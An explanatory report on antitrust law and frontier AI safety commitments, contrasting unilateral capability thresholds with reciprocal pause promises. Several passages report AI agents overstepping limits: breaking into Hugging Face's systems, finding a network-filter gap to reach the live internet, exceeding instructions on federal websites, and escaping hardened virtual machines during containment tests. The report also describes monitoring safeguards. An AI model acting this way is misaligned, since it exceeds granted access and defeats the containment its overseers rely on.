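# Reciprocal AI pause commitments and unilateral capability thresholds under antitrust law

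## Two kinds of safety commitment and the antitrust rule they face

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have made public promises about when they would hold a model back or stop work on one. Some of these promises depend only on what a company finds in its own model, while others take effect only if its competitors hold back too. United States antitrust law treats the two differently because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against collusion, applies only to agreements between separate firms. It does not cover a company that decides alone to halt its work, but several companies that halt together may have made an unlawful agreement not to compete, even if their motives were good.

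### A threshold and a conditional pause

OpenAI ties its promise to its own tests. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three model abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets a High and a Critical level for each ability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

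OpenAI had to use this rule in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Separately, AI agents working through a hacking test had broken into a third party's systems. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It continued smaller training runs under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that the company now judged its new safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly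 stronger protections. OpenAI assessed the model itself, chose how much to pause and decided when to resume. By its account, none of these decisions depended on whether Google or Anthropic also slowed down.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead described a conditional pause that June in its essay *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates to June 4. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did the same and systems existed to verify that they had. It added that a pause by one lab alone would change who was in front and accomplish much less.

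OpenAI's rule is a unilateral threshold policy, a company's own published rule on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and when it will not develop or deploy. The capability threshold is the defined level of dangerous ability that triggers the rule. Anthropic's statement has the structure of a reciprocal pause commitment, a promise to pause or slow development only if named or described competitors do the same. It is a weak example, because it says "We expect that we would" rather than "we will" and describes the competitors without naming them. But it still makes a pause depend on what competitors do, whereas OpenAI's thresholds depend on the capabilities of its own model.

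A single document can combine elements of both designs. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". It contains a rival-dependent clause, which is a term that changes a company's safeguards according to what its competitors do. Because Anthropic wrote the policy and can amend it alone, the clause is not by itself evidence that anyone else agreed to anything. Much of the legal difficulty arises because a company can act alone while still taking its rivals' conduct into account.

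Besides the developers, evaluators and governments also matter. Evaluators are organizations that test models for dangerous abilities. One of them, METR, has also compared the companies' policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features they share, a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right protections are ready. In a reciprocal pause, evaluators might also confirm that each company had stopped. Governments enforce antitrust law, could write binding rules, and host summits. Around the 2024 summit in Seoul, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each developer sets its own thresholds.

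### What Section 1 forbids

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Its text, reprinted in Applied Antitrust's *Antitrust Law*, outlaws any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains interstate or foreign trade. Taken literally, this would forbid a large part of ordinary business, since most contracts restrain somebody. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gives the example of two people who form a partnership and so restrain trade in some sense, but perhaps not unreasonably. Courts have therefore interpreted the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints of trade, and have done so since at least 1911, according to an overview by the Congressional Research Service (2005).

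A plaintiff's two main tasks are therefore to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. Below, "Section 1 agreement" means the contract, combination or conspiracy that the statute requires. It need not be a signed document. Courts can infer one from conduct and circumstances, though rivals who merely watch and copy one another have not agreed.

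A firm acting alone does not meet the agreement requirement, no matter how large it is or how drastic its decision, because a firm cannot contract or conspire with itself. The rule also has an economic rationale. Firms compete through their decisions about what to build, when to release it and what to charge, and the law is meant to keep each firm making those decisions independently. If one developer withholds a model, its customers can turn to rivals that have an incentive to serve them, unless the rivals have agreed to withhold their models too. A single firm can still violate the Sherman Act's separate ban on monopolization, but withholding its own best product is unlikely to do so, since that gives business to its rivals.

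A lone pause in AI development is legally safe because the other companies carry on, which is also why Anthropic thinks it accomplishes so little. Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a purely voluntary pause raises little concern because it lacks the agreement on which a Section 1 case depends. A joint pause that works would need commitment, notice to the other companies, verification and some penalty for cheating, but each of these is also evidence of an agreement and its terms. Companies that left them out would be safer in court but would have little reason to believe that the others had stopped.

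OpenAI's charter, an older statement of its principles, shows how a few words could turn a company's decision about itself into an agreement with a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a bare promise to stop competing might count as purely unilateral. The words "start assisting" bring in a second party, since the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the charter provides for "case-by-case agreements" on the details. Once OpenAI put the clause into practice, a court might see two competitors agreeing to restrict output. Felstead adds that this may never happen,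 because the charter has no measurable test for which project qualifies or when it has come close. The clause is therefore more useful as an illustration than as an example of a live legal risk.

Courts use one of two rules to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Most agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court examines the market, lets the defendants explain their purpose, and weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A small group, such as plain deals between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up a market, fall under the per se rule. Courts treat these as illegal without examining their reasons or effects, and in the words of the FTC "no defense or justification is allowed". The choice of rule could decide a case about an AI pause, because a court applying the per se rule would not consider evidence about why the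 models were dangerous. Agreements to limit output ordinarily get per se treatment too, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products. Felstead thinks a formal pausing agreement is at serious risk of per se condemnation, though he allows that a court might be more lenient toward pauses that are triggered by dangerous test results and monitored by outsiders.

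### Who can sue, and for what

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case over a joint slowdown. One is the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which enforces the Sherman Act in civil or criminal court. Every violation is technically a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The maximum corporate fine can increase to twice what the conspirators gained or twice what their victims lost, if either amount is above $100 million. AI executives probably face less risk of prosecution than these penalties suggest. An archived Department of Justice manual reserves criminal prosecution for "naked" or per se restraints among competitors, typically price fixing and bid rigging. A published safety pact looks little like a secret price cartel, but if a court viewed it as a naked limit on output,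 it would fall into the same legal category. The executives' protection therefore depends only on prosecutors' judgment. In a civil case the Department can also, according to *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals*, recover damages that the federal government itself suffered, which could matter now that agencies buy AI services.

The FTC does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but it can challenge much of the same conduct under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has held that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates this ban. The ban reaches further than Section 1 of the Sherman Act because it can cover an invitation to collude, meaning a proposal to a competitor to restrain competition together, even if nobody accepts. A company that announces it will pause if others do may therefore violate Section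 5 even without an agreement. The FTC can also investigate well before it has a case. Its 2025 memo on its own powers describes authority to investigate the conduct and practices of businesses across the economy (FTC, 2025).

State attorneys general can sue as private parties under federal antitrust law, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. Felstead points out that a federal decision not to enforce does not bind the attorneys general.

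Private plaintiffs have the strongest financial motive to sue. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the loss (treble damages) and ask the court to forbid the conduct in future. Suppose a court found that an unlawful slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $5 a month less. Each subscriber would have lost $60 over a year and could recover $180. A class action on behalf of a million subscribers, far fewer than the largest AI services have, could recover $180 million.

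Four paying users filed such a suit in federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Their proposed class action alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs object to an alleged private arrangement between competitors, not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. The filing is little evidence that the claim has merit, but it shows that the threat of private litigation is real and doesn't depend on a government agency deciding to act.

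Because any of these plaintiffs could sue, developers have sought an antitrust waiver, a loose term in the AI debate for any official assurance or exemption that would shield safety coordination from liability. They have asked both Congress and federal regulators for one. The Trump administration responded that the companies were trying to protect their own position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Even if a friendlier agency promised not to sue, states and private plaintiffs still could, and a company's lawyers have to plan for the plaintiff least sympathetic to the company.

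Developers keep publishing proposals that lean towards common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the proposal as having AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. Unlike one company's thresholds for its own models, this proposal calls for labs to "agree", a word that would likely concern an antitrust lawyer. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September complaint draws on the companies' own public statements. Developers who want to make public safety promises therefore need to know which wording turns those promises into an agreement.

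## Thresholds each developer sets for itself

METR introduced the idea of a written safety threshold in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind that September. The idea had spread to most of the industry's large firms by May 21, 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. More organizations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated on February 7, 2025.

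### What the Seoul signatories promised

AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered clauses. Each includes a promise and leaves some decisions to the company.

| Clause | What each company undertakes to do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | When to test during training, and how far to rely on outside evaluators |
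| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain them, and monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie, how to measure them, and which "trusted actors" to consult |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it | How large the remaining risk is |
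| V | Keep improving its ability to do all this, and take account of emerging best practice and international standards | How much to spend, and which practices to adopt |
| VI | Keep to clauses I–V, and assign people and resources to them | How to organize its internal oversight |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
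| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in judging its risks and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part at all |

Clause IV commits each signatory "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The clause makes no exception for a signatory whose competitors continue, and it does not require those competitors to stop too.

Companies may base a threshold on almost anything, including a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model runs, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. A company that sets its threshold very high therefore complies as fully as one that sets it low. Home governments may contribute "as appropriate", but no clause gives them or another signatory a veto. A company may also change its approach if it publishes the change and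 the reasons for it.

A few phrases concern more than each company's own conduct. Signatories promise to "work toward information sharing" but don't say with whom, and the best-practice language in clause V could gradually make their thresholds more similar. Whether the sixteen firms made a Section 1 agreement just by signing is a separate question, but under the text each firm still decides what it releases and when.

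### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* most clearly defines how a test leads to a decision. Its second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Staff evaluate a model in each tracked area and report to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. The group then reviews the proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

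Each step involves a good deal of judgment, as the Astra case showed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, though its rules had previously covered only training and evaluation runs. Further testing later resolved the doubt, and OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

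Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a document first published in May 2024, follows a similar sequence. The company identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, tests for them throughout the model's life, and plans its mitigations in advance. The plans cover security as well as release, because a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) could run it without the developer's protections. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the April 2026 update raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The analysis considers the update an improvement overall, but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment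 with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's policy worked in much the same way until February 2026. Each capability level had a matching set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and Anthropic had to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced that system with one based on disclosure, and version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, keeps the same structure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for better safeguards, and regular Risk Reports, in which it weighs what its models can do against the protections in place. The policy provides for outside review of these reports in some circumstances. A separate chapter lists the safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish an argument about risk, but crossing a threshold no longer automatically requires it to pause.

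### The same danger, three thresholds

All three companies track whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the same model might trigger one company's threshold and not another's. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the spread of capable AI models since then does not raise the baseline.

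Anthropic's lower threshold, as version 3.0 defined it, also concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but it covers significant help in both obtaining and deploying a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version referred to actors with low to medium resources. Its threshold depended on whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale in a set of reference scenarios.

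Suppose a model could guide a science graduate through making a known agent but couldn't help them use it as a weapon. OpenAI could rate the model High, because its definition requires only help with creating the threat. Anthropic's staff might conclude that the model fell short of their threshold, because their definition also includes deploying the threat. Google DeepMind's decision would depend on how much extra harm its analysts expected in their scenarios.

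The upper levels differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the production process without human intervention. A model reaches Anthropic's upper threshold if it can help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and there is no separate test for full automation. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had only one level in this domain.

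These differences are a safety problem because a person who cannot get dangerous help from one company's model may get it from another's. But they would help the companies in an antitrust case, because firms that had secretly agreed when to hold products back would probably want a common trigger, and these three do not have one.

### When a policy takes rivals into account

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the best-known clause that makes a developer's requirements depend on what its rivals do. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective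 than the rival's. The clause is based on marginal risk, since one more company withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once that ability is available elsewhere.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is right about the clause's scope, since the framework mentions both High and Critical capability. But OpenAI would also have to meet the other conditions, and the last of them bars it from lowering its standards to those of the least careful company.

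OpenAI's clause appears to be still in force, since it is part of Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, the latest published text. The company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, describes a framework still in preparation that would require a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before frontier training continued.

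Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 2.0, in October 2024, qualified this commitment with a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally.

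In its post about the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that some of the stronger safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone and that governments had been slow to act. The policy also includes the argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted this argument when OpenAI delayed Astra.

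Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with narrower ones tied to competitors, which version 3.4 still includes in an appendix. Anthropic committed to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also committed to delay development if it had a significant lead over them and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, but only while the lead lasted. The promise to pause alone therefore now applies mainly when pausing would harm Anthropic least. Google DeepMind once set a broader condition, warning in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

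Under its clause, OpenAI loosens its safeguards because a rival has failed to match them, whereas under its matching commitment, Anthropic tightens its safeguards because rivals have improved theirs. A promise to stop unless others go on has the same result as a promise to stop if others stop, but only when each company knows what the others are doing. When a company is unsure, it stays strict under a loosening clause until it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous, but under a tightening clause it carries on until it can confirm that its rivals have held back.

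A rival's release is usually public, so OpenAI could apply its clause by testing the product, much as a customer might. Restraint is harder to see from outside, and a developer that wanted proof would probably have to get it from the rival or an intermediary. Loosening a threshold in response to a release puts another product on the market, which competition law generally favors, whatever the consequences for safety. Tightening one in response to restraint can reduce what several companies offer at the same time, and a company that announces such a clause in advance tells its rivals how it would respond if they held back.

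Anthropic's matching commitment is not suspect by itself, because imitating a rival is not the same as agreeing with it. Its promise to delay while it has a lead raises even less concern, because the promise depends on how far behind its rivals are. This gives them a reason to catch up and no reason to slow down.

### What OpenAI halted in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, and its published thresholds explain only some of these decisions. In one early case, staff testing a model trained for long-running tasks saw failures that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of the model's full course of action before restoring limited use.

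OpenAI imposed a wider pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. The two-week August pause in reinforcement learning was a response to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. Many workloads stayed paused after those two weeks, until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also planned to delay Astra's release, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

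OpenAI's new safeguards include detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text that the model produces) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing for the model use it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it somewhat because the estimate doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing.

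Anthropic did not join the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. A plaintiff trying to prove that the two companies had agreed to slow down would have to explain why OpenAI paused training in August while Anthropic publicly argued that it didn't need to.

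The next halt began with a training run on September 20. An agent meant to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, in which OpenAI admits that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed the fix and tested the system against further attacks.

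Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced its training pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI added that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

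Only the August slowdown followed even partly from a capability threshold. OpenAI made the other decisions in response to how a model behaved or how well the company had contained it. OpenAI did more than its thresholds required, but they don't oblige it to do so again.

### How firmly a company can bind itself

Critics object that a company can rewrite a policy it alone controls. Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" in remarks that tbreak published. She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

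The policies' history strongly supports that objection. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating political manipulation as a risk under its framework and left it to its terms of service. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. That second change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards and the new High level describes its capability before them. Anthropic made a larger change when, after promising for more than two years to pause alone if necessary, it withdrew the promise by publishing a new version of its policy.

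The August 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. OpenAI announced it within two weeks of concluding that Astra might have reached the highest threshold in the existing framework, which is when outsiders would most want the rules to stay fixed. But the changes announced alongside it were stricter, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. A company that can revise its own policy can strengthen a rule that has proved too weak as well as escape one that has become inconvenient.

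A company can also avoid a commitment without rewriting it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, it can always conclude that its safeguards are sufficient.

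A threshold doesn't help if a company misjudges its own model, which can happen even when the company acts in good faith. Constantin reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face was not being monitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The people who assess a company's models also work for the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

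OpenAI stopped more than once while Anthropic continued, even though stopping hurt it. That counts against the view that unilateral policies are only publicity. But the August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and the September halt less than two, and a few months of one company's conduct is weak evidence of what it would do under heavier pressure. A harder test would be a pause long enough for a competitor to overtake OpenAI, the situation in which Anthropic decided it could no longer promise to stop.

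A developer's freedom to rewrite its policy also helps keep the policy unilateral, since rivals cannot rely on a promise that the developer may withdraw at any time. A developer that wanted to bind itself more firmly could give control over changes to someone other than a competitor, such as a regulator or independent trustees. The laws that now require published frameworks bind developers to some extent, though companies still set most of the thresholds themselves.

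## Pauses that depend on what rivals do

Developers make pauses conditional because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the labs instead want a neutral, government-backed way to confirm that a slowdown is happening and to hold everyone to the same rules. A small example shows where the pressure to keep going comes from and how much of it a conditional promise can remove.

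### Two developers, four outcomes

Suppose two equally strong developers each choose whether to continue or pause. The numbers show how well each developer does, counting revenue, market position and whatever else it cares about.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | Developer 2, rival 2 | Developer 4, rival 0 |
| Developer pauses | Developer 0, rival 4 | Developer 3, rival 3 |

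If the rival continues, the developer gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If the rival pauses, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. Continuing is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the labs in July 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An ordinary promise to pause does not help, because even a rival that believes the promise does better by continuing, getting 4 instead of 3.

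Now suppose each developer can promise "I pause if you pause", can see at once what the other is doing, and resumes as soon as the other does. Neither can get 4 or 0 any more. A developer that makes the promise gets 3 if its rival makes it too, and 2 if the rival refuses. A developer that refuses gets 2 whatever its rival does. So a developer loses nothing by promising and may gain a point, even if neither company has become more public-spirited.

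Whether a reciprocal pause holds depends almost entirely on how fast the companies can detect cheating. In a planned twelve-month pause, for example, suppose an honest developer receives a payoff of 3 a month, or 36 in total. A developer that cheats receives 4 a month until its rival notices and 2 a month after that. If the rival notices after four months, the cheater receives 32, less than it would have received by staying honest. If the rival takes eight months, the cheater receives 40. The break-even point is six months, though in practice it would probably come sooner because the cheater also keeps the lead it built in secret.

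*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a much fuller model of two firms that choose how fast to develop. In the model, when the risk of disaster is moderate, joint restraint lasts only if each firm can see the other's internal progress within a certain delay.

### When an accident would cost enough

The example so far leaves out accidents. Suppose each company that continues development adds an expected loss to both companies, because a disaster at either would bring public backlash, emergency regulation or worse.

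| Expected loss from each developer that continues | Both continue | One pauses alone | Both pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each | Pauser 0, rival 4 | 3 each | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | −1 each | Pauser −1.5, rival 2.5 | 3 each | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | −4 each | Pauser −3, rival 1 | 3 each | Pause, whatever the rival does |

With a loss of 1.5, a developer prefers to pause if its rival has paused (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to continue if its rival continues (−1 against −1.5). Each company needs assurance that the other will pause, and once it has that, it has no reason to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries instead of two firms, cites earlier work that describes the race as this kind of trust dilemma.

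With a loss of 3, a company does better by pausing even if its rival continues. If the rival won't stop, a conditional promise then leaves the company with −4 instead of the −3 it could have had by pausing.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges of risk. At low risk, the firms race. At moderate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. At high risk, mutual racing breaks down, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. The firms in their model care only about their own lost profits, and a firm that also cared about harm to others would hold back sooner. Fear of accidents may therefore do too little to slow profit-maximizing companies, since a disaster might harm the world far more than the company that causes it. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses is about how likely a disaster is and who would bear the harm.

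### Early promises and requests

A workable conditional pause has to specify what event triggers it, which rivals count, what they have to do, how anyone checks compliance, what ends the pause and who rules on doubtful cases. The proposals since 2018 differ a good deal in how many of these they settle, and most are not promises by a developer.

In the stop-and-assist clause of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that was close to succeeding and to help it instead. This condition is nearly the reverse of the one in a reciprocal pause, because OpenAI would stop while the rival carried on. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but did not say who would estimate the odds. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with good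 outcomes. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival.

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that the pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computing. It also argued that a public commitment by all labs would relieve the competitive pressure on each of them, much as the conditional promise does in the payoff example.

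Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. The Institute had asked all the labs to stop at once, but it had no way to make one lab's agreement lead to another's.

### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing

Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that ties the pause to test results. As Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes it, the scheme has five steps:

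1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure, pause work on similar models of their own, and hold back related research too.
4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
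5. Developers resume only if they meet set safety thresholds.

Here the other developers pause in response to evidence of danger, whereas in a plain "I pause if you pause" commitment they pause in response to a rival's restraint. A developer that reports a failed test does not fall behind its rivals, since they have to stop as well, so it has less reason to avoid testing or hide a bad result. But a company can lose months of work because another company's model failed, and it will be tempted to argue that its own model isn't "similar". This gives whoever defines "similar" a lot of power over the scheme.

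Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what holds a developer to the pause. Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and face only public pressure, so most of the temptation to continue remains. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with one another to have a third party test their models, to notify the others of a failure, and to pause until the thresholds are met. In the mutual-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure in its own model or a competitor's. Felstead thinks this could still function like a joint limit on output. In the last version, the law requires the pause, and developers need not promise each other anything.

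### The statements of 2026

By 2026 the concern had shifted from ever-larger models to AI that builds AI. The Anthropic Institute's June essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic does not think this has happened or is inevitable, but as evidence of the trend it reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase.

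In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered about 23% of the performance gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Favaro and Clark worry that rare faults in today's models could compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control.

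Anthropic expects that it would pause, but only if several well-resourced labs in more than one country agreed to stop under the same conditions and each could confirm that the others had. Favaro and Clark consider this harder than arms control because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a lab that quietly carried on could inherit the lead. They write that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they do not propose any of the three. The firmest commitment in the essay is to research verification and help build the systems for it.

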